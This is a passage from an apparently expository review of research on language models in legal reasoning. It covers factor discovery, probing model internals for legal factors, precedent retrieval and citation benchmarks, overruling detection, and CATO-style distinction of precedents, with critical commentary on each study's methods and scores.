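An expert's list of factors may leave something out, and courts occasionally recognise new factors as technology and social values change. In *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors*, Gray, Savelka and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could draw up the list itself. They again used traffic stop cases, for which they already had an expert list for comparison.

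GPT-4 first cut each opinion down to the court's analysis and conclusion. For 103 opinions, an attorney made the same selection by hand, and GPT-4's selections kept an average of 97% of the factors in the attorney's. Two models, GPT-4 Turbo and Meta's Llama 3.1, then read 50 of the shortened opinions in batches of ten, because models can overlook material in the middle of a long prompt. The prompt explained the legal question and what a factor is, and gave only one example of a factor, F1 (disclosure in negotiations) from trade secret law.

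The resulting list of factors was rough and repetitive. The next step was to merge the duplicates and define each factor broadly enough to cover its different forms, but narrowly enough to distinguish it from the others. A person with no background in this area did this after reading three cases, and the models did it separately with the same instructions.

To compare the lists, the researchers tested how well each one helped to predict court decisions. A model marked each factor on the list as present or absent in each case. Two standard statistical methods then used these marks to predict whether the court had found reasonable suspicion. Courts had found it in 71% of the cases, so always guessing "yes" would have been right that often. The researchers therefore scored the predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better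 than chance.

| Factor list | Who labelled the cases | Elastic net | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert list | Expert | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Expert list | Llama 3 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Expert list | GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Rough list refined by a person | Llama 3 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Rough list refined by a person | GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Rough list refined by a model | Llama 3 | 0.24 | under 0.1 |
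| Rough list refined by a model | GPT-4o | 0.36 | 0.20 |

When Llama 3 did the labelling, the list refined by a person did much better than the one refined by a model. With GPT-4o, the difference was small, and which list did better depended on the method. The researchers held back a fifth of the cases for testing, which is about 35 if they used all 174 in their sample. With so few cases, a score of 0.56 could reflect a true value anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.75, so only the largest gaps in the table are good evidence of a real difference.

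Some of Llama's factors were too broad to be useful, such as "Unusual Behavior", and others were oddly narrow, such as excessive attention to luggage or packages. When the researchers compared definitions by similarity of meaning, six of Llama's factors matched nothing on the expert list, and eight expert factors had no counterpart on Llama's list.

Every list, including the one the person had refined, treated the officer's training and experience as a factor. Court opinions in this area mention it constantly, but it affects whether to believe the officer and is not a fact about the driver. Other mistaken factors included the length of the stop, which is a separate legal issue, and a police dog's reaction to the car, which comes too late because the officer needs reasonable suspicion before using the dog. Someone who had studied this area of law would probably have avoided these mistakes,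 but the person refining the list had read only three cases.

Predicting outcomes is a poor way to catch such errors. If courts tend to side with experienced officers, an officer's experience helps predict the result even though it is not a legal reason for it. A judge's analysis also differs from the material a lawyer starts with, because the judge has already picked out the facts that matter and is explaining a decision. A model that reads the analysis therefore avoids much of the task of finding the relevant facts.

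One factor that Llama generated, "Use of Disguise or Deception", may be an addition to the expert list. Its example was packages wrapped in Christmas paper to make a driver look innocent. Gray and colleagues traced this to a passage they had not noticed before in a Pennsylvania case, *Commonwealth v. Valdivia*, in which a trooper described such wrapping as a common smugglers' trick around the holidays. They think disguise could be a new factor or a type of an existing one, suspicious luggage, depending on whether judges have relied on it in other cases.

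### How strongly a factor applies

Marking a factor only as present or absent, as CATO did when it replaced HYPO's scales, loses information. A driver whose hands tremble slightly and one who is sweating, shaking and unable to answer questions both count as nervous, but a court may give the second driver's behaviour much more weight. *Generating Legal Arguments with Automatically Identified Factor Magnitudes* (2025) addresses this problem by identifying each factor's magnitude, or how strongly it applies in a case. The paper prompts a language model with a few worked examples to identify magnitudes in opinions, and some versions of the prompt also include definitions from WordNet, a database of English word meanings. It then shows how a lawyer could use the magnitudes in an argument, for instance to distinguish a precedent about an extremely nervous driver from a new case in which the driver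 was only a little tense.

The answer key is harder to write when it must record the degree of a fact as well as its presence. Two annotators who agree that a driver was nervous may disagree about how nervous. Judges' adjectives are only a rough guide, because one judge may call a driver "extremely nervous" for behaviour that another would call "somewhat nervous". A model that compares the two cases by those words will find a difference that may not exist.

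Lists of factors also change. A program trained to recognise 18 factors typically needs retraining when an expert adds a nineteenth. A general language model only needs a longer prompt, but prompts become expensive and less reliable as the list grows. In *Retrieval-Based Multi-Label Legal Annotation* (2026), Zhang, Savelka and Ashley propose labelling a new document by comparing it with a collection of labelled documents and label descriptions. An existing model converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The program then finds the items in the collection nearest to the new document and uses their labels. Adding a factor means adding its description and some examples to the collection, with no retraining.

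The paper's subtitle calls the method "hallucination-free". A program like this can only choose from existing labels, so it cannot make one up, but it can still choose the wrong one. F16 and F25 would be a hard test for it, because a story in which the rival could have analysed the adhesive and one in which it did are otherwise similar, and each is likely to be among the other's nearest neighbours.

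### Looking for factors inside a model

All of these studies evaluate a model by the labels it produces, which do not show whether it responded to the legal fact, to familiar wording or to the kind of business involved. In October 2026, Zhang and Ashley tried to learn more by examining the numbers a model computes as it processes text.

They used three small models whose internals can be inspected, Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B and Google's Gemma 2 2B. The names give the approximate number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, in billions. The data were the short generated passages described in the previous section. Of these, 6,992 contain a factor, with between 217 and 324 passages for each of the 26 factors, and 901 contain none. The human check mentioned earlier covered eight passages per factor and twelve with no factor. They fitted the classifiers on about half of the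 passages and tested them on the other half.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment. Zhang and Ashley took the activations at roughly a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through each model and averaged them over the passage. For each factor, they then fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. A high total means the factor is probably present. Fitting a probe sets these weights without changing the language model.

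AUC (area under the curve) measures how well each probe separates passages that contain a factor from passages that don't. It is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen passage with the factor than to a randomly chosen passage without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. At the best of the three layers, every factor in every model had an AUC between 0.998 and 1.000.

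The word-based program mentioned earlier also came close to a perfect score, without using a language model. A model's activations carry a great deal of information about the words it has just read, so a probe may succeed by detecting the same vocabulary. Zhang and Ashley acknowledge that the probe's result does not separate the factor from the wording that expresses it.

The second experiment tested whether a few internal signals would be enough. A single activation usually mixes several kinds of information. A sparse autoencoder is another network, trained to separate them by expressing the activations in terms of a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active for any given word. The one for Qwen3-8B has 65,536 features at each layer tested. Ideally, a feature would correspond to something a person could recognise, such as talk of secrecy or contracts, but this isn't guaranteed.

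Alibaba and Google had already published sparse autoencoders for these models. For each factor, Zhang and Ashley ranked the autoencoder features by how well each one alone separated the passages in the first half, then tested a classifier using only the best feature or the best five. The table gives the average AUC across the 26 factors at each model's middle layer.

| Features used | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 2 2B |
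|---|---|---|---|
| Five chosen at random | 0.551 | 0.534 | 0.578 |
| Best one | 0.944 | 0.954 | 0.950 |
| Best five | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.986 |

Five well-chosen features therefore do almost as well as the full activations. With only one feature and the best layer for each factor, the scores ranged from 0.86 to 1.00. Deception (F26) scored 0.999 or better in all three models. The hardest factor was F14, the use of restricted materials, at 0.86 to 0.91, but using five features raised its score to about 0.97. The researchers chose the best layer using the test passages, which inflates the single-feature scores, but probably only slightly, because the best layer typically beat the next by only about 0.01.

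A feature can score highly on a factor without being the model's representation of it. When the researchers repeated the selection for Qwen3-8B on resampled passages, four factors did not meet their stability standard. For those four, the five selected features changed between samples, but the classifiers predicted about equally well. Several features evidently carry similar information, and which ones are selected can depend on the sample.

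### One feature for "could" and "did"

In Qwen3-1.7B, the best single feature for F16 was also the best for F25. Zhang and Ashley suggest that this feature responds to both questions about the same activity. A feature that is active whenever a passage is about reverse engineering would fit this result, but would not capture the legal difference between the two factors.

The AUC could easily hide such a failure. A classifier for F25 has to rank F25 passages above all others, and only about 3 or 4% of those others are about F16. A feature that was equally active for both factors and inactive for everything else would do no better than chance at telling F25 passages from F16 ones, but its AUC would still be about 0.98. The actual feature scored 0.951 on F25. The test for F16 does not help, because it leaves out passages whose facts imply F16. That includes F25 passages, since a product that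 someone has reverse-engineered can be reverse-engineered.

The full activations evidently contain information that separates the two factors. An AUC of 0.998 means that at most 0.2% of the comparisons came out in the wrong order. Even if all of those were between F25 and F16 passages, the probe must have ranked more than nine in ten such pairs correctly. But it may have found only a difference in wording. Passages about F16 are likely to contain phrases such as "could be" and "would allow", which a classifier that counts words can also use.

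Near-copies, like the first two valve stories in the previous section, would be a better test. Zhang and Ashley propose such passages, for example one in which someone other than the plaintiff took the security measures. That passage would mention locks and passwords but would not contain F6. They also want to match passages for length, since some with and without a factor differ in length, and to try the same classifiers on full judicial opinions. In those opinions, the parties dispute the facts and the evidence for one factor may be scattered over many pages, so a feature that works on a passage of two to four sentences could easily fail.

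None of these tests would show whether a model uses the information, because a probe can read a factor from activations that have no effect on what the model writes. To find out, researchers would have to intervene, for instance by suppressing the shared feature in Qwen3-1.7B while the model reads about the adhesive and checking whether its answer about reverse engineering changes. Zhang and Ashley leave that experiment to future work. If suppressing the feature changed the model's answers both about what the rival could do and about what it did, that would be fairly good evidence that the model relies on one signal for two different legal facts.

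## Finding a precedent, stating its holding and checking that it still stands

Suppose the adhesives maker's lawyer needs a case to rebut the argument that anyone could have worked out the formula. A search for similar text might turn up a case about two adhesives companies arguing over a late delivery. *Mason*, the Lynchburg Lemonade case, would be far more useful because it ruled on easily duplicated recipes, but it shares few words with the new dispute. After finding it, the lawyer must state its holding without exaggeration and check that no later court has rejected it.

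### Similar text and useful precedents

Many search programs rank cases by comparing embeddings, so they favour cases with similar wording or subject matter. Shu, Demeter and colleagues (2024) argue in *LawLLM* that the similar cases these programs find may not be precedents, and they tested models separately on finding similar cases and finding precedents. In both tasks, a model was given an American case and had to pick one of ten candidates. The right answer in the first task was the candidate with the closest embedding. In the second, it was a case with a recorded precedent link to the given case, and the other nine candidates merely resembled the given case. LawLLM is a version of Google's Gemma-7B that Shu and colleagues trained on both tasks.

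| Model | Picked the most similar case | Picked the precedent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 21.9% | 15.4% |
| GPT-4 | 27.4% | 26.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 18.1% | 18.7% |
| LawLLM | 29.8% | 31.8% |
| Random choice | 10% | 10% |

Shu and colleagues conclude that precedents are harder to identify because a model can't rely on similar wording. GPT-3.5's scores fit that conclusion, but GPT-4's fell by only about one point, and Gemma-7B and LawLLM did slightly better on precedents. The first column is also hard to interpret because all ten candidates are close to the original case. A model scores by picking the one that an embedding program ranks closest, which lawyers don't need to know. The distinction is still useful, but these scores, from models that are now obsolete, are weak evidence for it.

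A judgment may deal with several legal issues, so a lawyer who has found the right case still has to find the right passage. Premasiri and Ranasinghe (2026), in *UK-PRBENCH*, collected 64,284 British judgments and looked for paragraphs that cite a specific paragraph of an earlier case. They replaced the citations with placeholders and tested whether embedding models could find the cited paragraph among 8,739 candidates. (These models only rank texts and do not write answers.)

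Without special training, the best models ranked the cited paragraph first for 40% of the 4,403 test queries, and the better of them placed it in the top fifty for 81%. Training on examples of the task raised the best scores to 54% and 88%. When the models were also given the paragraphs before and after each one, the best trained model ranked the right passage first for only 49% of queries but placed it in the top fifty for 93%. The effect of training varied greatly, and one small model fell from 36% to 3%. Every model was trained with the same settings, which may have been wrong for that one.

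A lawyer willing to skim fifty paragraphs might find this good enough, but a real search would cover far more than 8,739 paragraphs. The queries are also easier than a client's story in one respect, because a judge who cites a paragraph has already read it and may quote or paraphrase it, and the placeholders hide only the name of the case. On the other hand, the test counts uncited paragraphs as wrong, even though Premasiri and Ranasinghe acknowledge that they can be relevant.

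In COLIEE, the annual competition, the first task is to find the cases that a judgment cited, and the second is to find the paragraph of a given case that supports a stated decision. Teams typically combine several methods. The first-task system in *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (2026), built for that year's competition, begins with both a word-matching search and an embedding search. The multi-stage system in *NOWJ@COLIEE 2025* (2025), which combines embedding models and language models, won the second task that year. A lawyer can't tell from that win alone how often the system finds the right paragraph.

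Chat models can also choose among cases that someone else has found. Vals AI's *CaseLaw* (2026) supplies recent Canadian decisions and asks private questions about them, including which decision is the most relevant precedent for a situation. In May 2026 the best model, xAI's Grok 4.3, answered 79% of all the questions correctly, but there is no separate score for the questions about precedents. OpenAI's GPT 5.5 scored 66%, below the much older GPT 4.1 at 70%, but the test has only a few hundred questions, so the gap could be due to chance. Vals AI has retired the test because scores had stopped rising. When newer models do no better than older ones, the remaining errors may reflect the form of the answers or the answer key more than legal skill.

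### Citing cases from memory

People also ask chatbots for cases without giving them anything to search. Chen and colleagues' LegalCiteBench tested 21 models this way, scoring their answers against the citations in the opinion behind each question. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, had an F1 score of 6.8 out of 100. A model would score about that if it named ten cases and one of them was among the twenty in the answer key. Giving the models two to four of the citations and asking for the rest did not help, and the best score was 6.4.

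These scores are low partly because of how the test works. In one question, a New Hampshire lawyer wants to argue that the evidence did not prove an intent to sell drugs. The answer key includes 135 S. Ct. 1609, which is *Rodriguez v. United States*, a Supreme Court decision about how long police may prolong a traffic stop. The question doesn't mention a stop, so a good lawyer would have no reason to cite *Rodriguez*. A model that did cite it, but only by its official citation, 575 U.S. 348, would get no credit because the grader matches citation text. The models also had to keep their answers to about 400 tokens (words or word fragments), which is too short for some of the longer lists.

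Chen and colleagues also report a "misleading answer rate", which is the share of answers scoring 40 or less that named a specific case or citation. The rate was 89% for GPT-5-mini and above 94% for the other twenty models. An answer that names a real, relevant case also counts as misleading if the original opinion happened not to cite that case, so the rate is not the share of answers with invented cases. The paper does not report how many of the unmatched citations its reviewers found to be invented. The prompt also instructed models to act as legal research experts and list the cases directly, which discourages them from declining to answer.

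In a follow-up experiment, Chen and colleagues told three small open models not to guess if they were unsure of a citation. The share of questions on which the models abstained rose from 0% to 37% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 10% to 30% for Qwen3-14B, and from 0% to only 2% for Mistral 7B. None gave more correct citations. A warning in the prompt can therefore spare a lawyer some wrong citations, but most answers from these models still contained them.

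The paper concludes that models are better at checking citations than at producing them, but in one of its checking tasks most of the 21 models showed little sign of being able to do so. The task is to read a paragraph of legal analysis and say whether its citation contains an error, such as a wrong page number. Scores ranged from 41 to 76, far above those for recall. However, a model that always reported an error and never supplied the right citation would score exactly 40, because the marking scheme gives that answer two points out of five whether or not there is an error. Sixteen of the models scored between 41 and 48. SaulLM-54B, which was trained on legal texts, did much better, scoring 76.

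### Stating a holding

CaseHOLD, a benchmark that Lucia Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2021, turns the task of stating a holding into a choice among five statements. The model reads a passage that cites a case and picks the statement of that case's holding that belongs there. An item based on the trust example from the first section might say that good faith does not always protect someone who receives trust property, then cite a case "holding that" and leave a blank. The options might be:

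- a recipient who paid nothing for trust property must return it
- a buyer who paid full price for trust property may keep it
- a trustee who loses trust property must compensate the beneficiary
- a beneficiary who delays too long loses the right to sue
- a court may replace a trustee who acts dishonestly

The first option is right, and guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The model never reads the cited case. It only has to pick the statement that fits the passage, which already contains much of the answer. LegalBench has a similar task that starts from the question the Supreme Court agreed to decide. For *Rodriguez*, the question would be whether police may prolong a completed traffic stop to bring in a drug-sniffing dog, and the right option would be that they may not do so without reasonable suspicion.

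Both formats test whether a model can recognise a suitable holding, which is easier than working one out from an opinion. They also tend to leave out the hardest part, deciding how broad the holding is. In the trust example, the wrong options are about different legal points, so a reader can reject them without considering breadth. A harder item on *Donoghue v Stevenson* would offer five versions of its holding, from narrowest to broadest. But lawyers might disagree about the right answer, which is probably why a test with a fixed answer key would exclude such items.

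Another way to test knowledge of holdings is to ask whether a lawyer may cite a certain case for a certain principle. LegalCiteBench has 6,377 questions like this, and the models scored between 67 and 96. One prompt begins with a statement that the Utah Supreme Court stressed the importance of statutory time limits in the *Womack* estate case, then asks whether the lawyer can cite *Clayton v. University of Kansas Hospital Authority* for that principle in probate cases. The expected answer is that the lawyer can't and that the right case is *Womack*. A model can get full marks by comparing the two names and copying the first one, without any knowledge of either case.

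The ranking of the models also suggests that the task measures something other than legal knowledge. Mistral 7B scored highest, with 96, and a DeepSeek model with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 91. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was the best at recalling citations, scored 70. A more cautious model might hesitate to approve a citation because the prompt states the principle loosely, and the marking scheme would penalise that hesitation. Chen and colleagues do not say whether this happened.

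### Naming and confirming an overruled decision

To check that a precedent still stands, a lawyer looks for later cases that may have rejected it. In the overruling study, Zhang and colleagues gave each model the full text of the later opinion, including any dissents, so the models did not have to search for it. The three tasks, described earlier, were to name every decision that the opinion overruled, confirm a true overruling, and reject the same claim with the two cases reversed.

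| Model | Named every overruled case | Confirmed the overruling | Rejected the reversed claim | Average of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.19% | 75.42% | 100% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.31% | 42.37% | 100% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.47% | 6.36% | 62.71% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.85% | 11.86% | 91.95% | 52% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.12% | 1.27% | 97.46% | 49% |

Zhang and colleagues argue that the models rely on "shallow logical heuristics". They point out that the models did much better on the reversed claim, which a model can reject just by comparing dates, than on the true one. But, as noted earlier, a program that always answered "false" would show the same contrast and average 50% over the two tasks. Flash-Lite and Qwen3 averaged close to 50%, and Flash, which often answered "unknown", averaged less. The models' high scores on the reversed claim therefore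 do not show that they understood even the dates.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better than 50%, so they cannot have been giving the same answer every time. They also cannot have been judging by dates alone. The overruling case is always the later one, so a model that looked only at dates would have confirmed every true claim, but GPT-5 rejected 55 of them. It may have misread those opinions or rejected the claims because the Court overruled only part of the earlier decision, but the paper does not analyse the 55 answers.

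Gemini 2.5 Pro named every overruled decision in 173 cases but confirmed the overruling in only 100. So in at least 73 cases, it could name the overruled decision but did not confirm the overruling when asked directly. This is probably not because it misunderstood the opinions. It may need more certainty before it answers "true", as its many "unknown" answers also suggest.

A better test of shallow reasoning would add pairs in which the later opinion discusses the earlier one but only distinguishes or limits it. The model couldn't rule out an overruling from the dates alone, so it would have to read the opinion to answer correctly. Some of these questions would be hard for people too, because dissenting judges sometimes accuse the majority of overruling a case that the majority claims to have distinguished.

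Some wrong answers to the first task left out one of several overruled cases, others named a case that the opinion mentions but does not overrule, and a few named a case that does not appear in the opinion at all. For example, *Garland v. Washington* (1914) overruled *Crain v. United States*, but Flash-Lite answered *Miles v. Graham*, which the Supreme Court did not decide until 1925. The Court overruled *Miles* in *O'Malley v. Woodrough* in 1939, so Flash-Lite may have drawn on its training data instead of the text.

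Zhang and colleagues use this answer as their only example in support of another conclusion, that models handle time well in simple tasks but lose track of it in complex ones. They do not say how often such mistakes occurred. The answer came from one of the weakest models tested, which also got 8% of the simple questions wrong. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all the simple questions correctly, and the paper has no example of either model making this mistake.

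### Old opinions and long ones

GPT-5 named every overruled case for 82.47% of the opinions from 1954 onwards, 53.85% of those from 1882 to 1953 and 35.29% of those from 1810 to 1881. The oldest group is small, but the drop between the two later groups is unlikely to be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores for the same periods were 74.68%, 72.31% and 64.71%, a decline that could easily be due to chance. Of the two models that did well overall, only GPT-5 clearly did worse on older cases, although Zhang and colleagues describe this as a problem for all the models.

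They attribute the decline to archaic language and unfamiliar citation styles. This may be part of the reason, but Gemini did fairly well on the same opinions. GPT-5 may also have relied more on its memory of well-known modern overrulings, in which case its score would fall as the cases became more obscure. Asking the question without supplying the opinion, as discussed earlier, would help tell the two explanations apart.

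Some opinions may also have been too long for GPT-5. The study gives the model's context window, the most text it can process at once, as 128,000 tokens. English text typically has about four tokens for every three words, so the longest opinion, at 116,455 words, has about 155,000 tokens and would not fit if the study's figure is right. But the median opinion has only about 23,000 tokens, so length probably doesn't explain most of the 68 cases that GPT-5 got wrong. All of the opinions should have fitted within the other models' windows, which range from 262,144 to one million tokens.

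Qwen3's score of 2% is surprising, because the researchers chose it for being one of the three best models on a leaderboard for long documents. A fault in the set-up, such as trouble with the required output format, could produce a score that low. Without an analysis of Qwen3's answers, the score is poor evidence that it cannot read an opinion.

### Milder kinds of negative treatment

A precedent can lose force without being overruled if a later court criticises it, confines it to its facts or declines to follow it. American lawyers usually check for this with a commercial citator such as Shepard's or KeyCite, whose editors label how later cases treat an earlier one. In 2018 the law librarian Paul Hellyer compared three of these services and found that they missed or mislabelled many negative treatments.

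*Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested language models on 239 citations, using Hellyer's corrected labels. The models chose from five broad labels in one test and about 16 narrower ones in another. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the broad labels, with 79.1% correct, and GPT-5-mini did best on the narrower ones, with 67.7%. However, 156 of the 239 citations fall under the broad label "limited or distinguished", so a program that always gave that answer would be right 65% of the time. One that always chose the narrower label "distinguished by" would be right about 55% of the time.

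The next table shows Gemini 2.5 Flash's results on the broad labels. The citation counts add up to more than 239 because experts accepted more than one label for some citations.

| Label | Citations | Share the model found | Share correct when it used the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalidated | 30 | 70% | 84% |
| Criticised or questioned | 49 | 55% | 79% |
| Limited or distinguished | 156 | 80% | 95% |
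| Conflict noted | 16 | 75% | 35% |
| Neutral | 10 | 50% | 33% |

A lawyer would worry most about the first row, "Invalidated", which covers cases that a court has overruled or reversed. The model missed nine of the 30. It may have given another acceptable label for a few of those, since it could choose only one. But a lawyer who relied on the model could still easily cite a case that is no longer good law.

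The last row is based on only ten citations, which the commercial services had wrongly flagged as negative. The model recognised that five of them were not negative. The test includes no other ordinary citations, because Hellyer started from cases that the services had already flagged. In practice, most citations are probably neutral, so a model that reads criticism into half of them would produce many false alarms.

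In one of the mistakes, for example, the model concluded that a court had narrowed *Kail v. Heckler*, when the court had only rejected a claimant's overly broad reading of it. Another supposed mistake is easier to defend. A court declined to follow *In re Matthews* because the rule in that case led to "unintended and inequitable results". The model called this criticism and the answer key called it "not followed", which the broad labels group with distinguishing, but both descriptions seem accurate.

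Some mistakes matter more than others, so Demir and Canbaz placed the broad labels on a scale from 1 for neutral to 5 for invalidated and measured how far each answer was from the right one. Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by 0.39 points on average. Any model that is right more than half the time will have a median error of zero, which Demir and Canbaz present as a significant finding. The published label counts imply that always answering "limited or distinguished" would give an average error of roughly 0.4 to 0.6, and most of the other results fall in that range. The scale also counts calling an overruled case neutral as the same four-point error as calling a neutral case overruled, although the first mistake could lose a client's case and the second might only take the lawyer an hour to check.

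It is also unclear how much the models had to read. The paper says in one place that they saw only the paragraphs discussing the cited case, and in another that they saw the whole opinion. If they saw only those paragraphs, the test measures whether a model can classify a treatment that someone else has already found. Otherwise, the model also had to find the treatment in an opinion averaging about 7,300 tokens, and Demir and Canbaz note that the decisive words are sometimes in a footnote.

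### When the old rule still applies

After a court abandons a precedent, the old rule may still govern earlier events. *CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026) tests models on this using Korean law, where the Supreme Court can replace its own precedents when it sits as a full court. A model reads a summary of a judgment and a description of a later change in the law. From four combinations of dates for the unlawful act and the trial, it then picks the one that would lead to the same result as the judgment. Of the 100 questions, 48 involve a change of precedent, and the rest involve amended or unconstitutional statutes.

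Random guessing would get 25% right. With the least reasoning before it answered, GPT-5 scored 33% overall, with 60% on questions where the new rule applied and 5% on those where the old one did. A score so far below chance suggests that it usually assumed the new rule applied. With more reasoning, its score rose to 63% overall and 49% on questions about the old rule. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reached 77% overall with a low reasoning setting. Jung and colleagues do not report results separately for questions about precedents, so the models may do better or worse on those than on the ones about statutes.

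The benchmark also includes questions about why the outcome of similar cases changed. The possible answers are that a court reversed a precedent, or that legislation, society's values or the factual background changed. In the 26 questions where the reversal is the right answer, GPT-5 chose it 24% of the time with the least reasoning and 54% with a little more, while Gemini 3 Flash went from 15% to 45%. Both models often chose another answer, even though the prompt described the change.

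## Distinguishing a precedent from a new case

A lawyer whose opponent cites a precedent that is still good law will usually look for a difference between the cases that lets the court distinguish it. This takes skill because the other side may be able to explain the difference away. For example, a defendant might argue that the plaintiff never locked up its formula, while the plaintiff in the earlier case did. The plaintiff's lawyer could answer that everyone who saw the formula had signed a confidentiality agreement.

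The CATO program generated arguments like this in the 1990s. Kevin Ashley and Vincent Aleven describe its methods for emphasising and downplaying differences in *Reasoning Symbolically About Partially Matched Cases* (1997). Zhang and colleagues turned these ideas into exact rules, wrote a solver that applies them, and tested whether language models could apply them too.

### Which distinctions are significant

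The procedure starts by listing the distinctions. Call the side that won the precedent W and the side that lost it L, as before. A factor is a distinction if

- it favours W and is present in the precedent but missing from the new case, or
- it favours L and is present in the new case but missing from the precedent.

Other differences don't count as distinctions, because they make the new case at least as strong for W as the precedent was. If there are no distinctions, the court must follow the precedent under the result model described earlier. A single distinction frees the court to decide either way, and the remaining steps assess how well that distinction would hold up in argument.

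The next step follows each distinction up the factor hierarchy. A path is strong if all its links are strong, and weak otherwise. An opposing factor in the same case blocks a weak path if its own path to the same concern is strong. A factor gives effective support for a concern if its path is strong, or weak but unblocked.

Suppose security measures are strong evidence of efforts to keep information secret, and a waiver of confidentiality is weak evidence against such efforts. In a case with both, the security measures block the waiver, and only the plaintiff has effective support on that concern. If both were weak evidence, neither would block the other, and both sides would have effective support.

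The last step is to examine the case that lacks the factor. A lawyer can emphasise the distinction if the factor effectively supports some concern or issue and this case has no substitute that effectively supports it for the same side. The opposing lawyer can downplay the distinction if the case has such a substitute. A distinction is significant if one lawyer can emphasise it and the other cannot downplay it.

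For any one concern, lawyers can either emphasise a factor or downplay it, but not both. But a factor usually leads to several concerns and issues, so a lawyer may be able to emphasise it on one while the opponent downplays it on another. The rules treat such a distinction as not significant, because one substitute is enough to defeat it.

### Two pairs worked through

In the F19 pair from the first section, the defendant won the precedent on F19 (no security measures) alone. The new case adds F23 (waiver of confidentiality) and F21 (the employee knew that the information was confidential). F23 also favours the defendant, so F21 is the only distinction.

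F19 and F23 cannot block F21 because, unlike F21, they do not concern notice of confidentiality. The precedent has no factor favouring the plaintiff, so the new plaintiff can emphasise F21 and the defendant cannot point to a substitute. F21 is therefore significant, and Zhang and colleagues take this to suggest that the precedent should not apply.

This answer depends on where the hierarchy puts the waiver (F23). In Bench-Capon's own tree of trade secret issues, F23 and F21 both bear on notice of confidentiality, and F23 outweighs F21. He cites *Ecologix v. Fansteel*, in which the defendant won despite knowing that the information was confidential (F21). If F23 had a strong path to that concern and F21 a weak one, F23 would block F21, and F21 would no longer be significant. The plaintiff could still try to distinguish *Ecologix*, because the plaintiff in that case had also revealed its information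 in negotiations (F1).

An invented pair of cases shows how a lawyer can explain away a distinction. The table omits the factors about misappropriation, which are the same in both cases.

| Factor | Precedent (plaintiff won) | New case |
|---|---|---|
| F6: plaintiff took security measures | Yes | No |
| F10: plaintiff revealed the information to outsiders | Yes | Yes |
| F12: outsiders received the information under restrictions | No | Yes |

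The new case has F12 (the plaintiff restricted disclosures to outsiders), so it must also have F10 (the plaintiff made disclosures to outsiders). F10 is not a distinction because the precedent has it too. F12 is only in the new case, but it is not a distinction either, because it favours the plaintiff, who won the precedent. The only distinction is F6 (the plaintiff took security measures), which the new case lacks.

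The defendant will say that the earlier plaintiff protected its information and this one did not. The plaintiff can answer that it made outsiders promise confidentiality, which was also an effort to maintain secrecy. Bench-Capon's tree supports this answer because both factors bear on whether the plaintiff maintained secrecy, F6 directly and F12 through the measures taken towards outsiders. Zhang and colleagues use a hierarchy that also has a general concern about secrecy efforts and a narrower one about outsiders, and their descriptions of F6 and F12 are consistent with this reading.

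The answer works only if F10 does not block F12. If revealing the information were strong evidence against secrecy and the restrictions only weak evidence for it, F12 would give no effective support, and F6 would be significant after all. At least one court has given the restrictions more weight than the disclosure. In *Boeing v. Sierracin* (1987), Boeing won even though it had shown its cockpit window designs to outside suppliers, whom it had required to sign confidentiality agreements.

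Even if F12 is a valid substitute, the defendant's lawyer may object that agreements with outsiders do little to stop an employee from taking the files. CATO partly accounted for this by treating a substitute as more persuasive if it shared a closer ancestor with the missing factor in the hierarchy. Under the new study's rules, a substitute that shares only a top-level issue with the missing factor counts as much as one that serves the same immediate concern.

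### Results on the three tasks

Zhang and colleagues generated 253 pairs of four-factor cases for each of three tasks. In the first task, the model lists all the distinctions between the two cases. In the second, it gets one distinction and the hierarchy, written out as a text diagram, and judges whether lawyers could emphasise or downplay that distinction. In the third, it has to find all the significant distinctions itself. The prompts include the definitions, a step-by-step procedure and one example.

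Five of the six models were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. One was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The sixth was a version of Qwen3 that answers directly.

| Model | Listed all distinctions | Judged one distinction | Found all significant distinctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92.09% | 23.32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 85.77% | 21.74% |
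| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 100% | 78.66% | 33.99% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 77.08% | 22.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 64.82% | 11.46% |
| Qwen3-235B, non-thinking | 100% | 30.04% | 0.00% |

The first task only requires comparing two short lists, which a few lines of code could do. The researchers focus on the last column, describe the drop as a collapse, and conclude that models cannot yet combine several steps of legal analysis reliably enough for use in practice.

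The two versions of Qwen3 give good evidence that working through the steps helps, although their training also differed. The prompts asked for the analysis in a fixed output format, and the printed examples of that format contain only the final answer. The format may therefore have kept the non-thinking version from writing out any steps. Asking it to do so before answering would show how much of the gap between the two versions comes from the training.

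It is unclear what the second task scored. According to its description, a model had to judge correctly both whether the distinction could be emphasised and whether it could be downplayed, but the printed prompt has the model judge only whether the distinction is significant. The non-thinking Qwen3 scored 30%. If the task was a single yes-or-no question, reversing all of Qwen3's answers could have scored about 70%, which is better than Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the task required both judgements, random guessing would score about 25%, only slightly worse than Qwen3.

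### How far small errors add up

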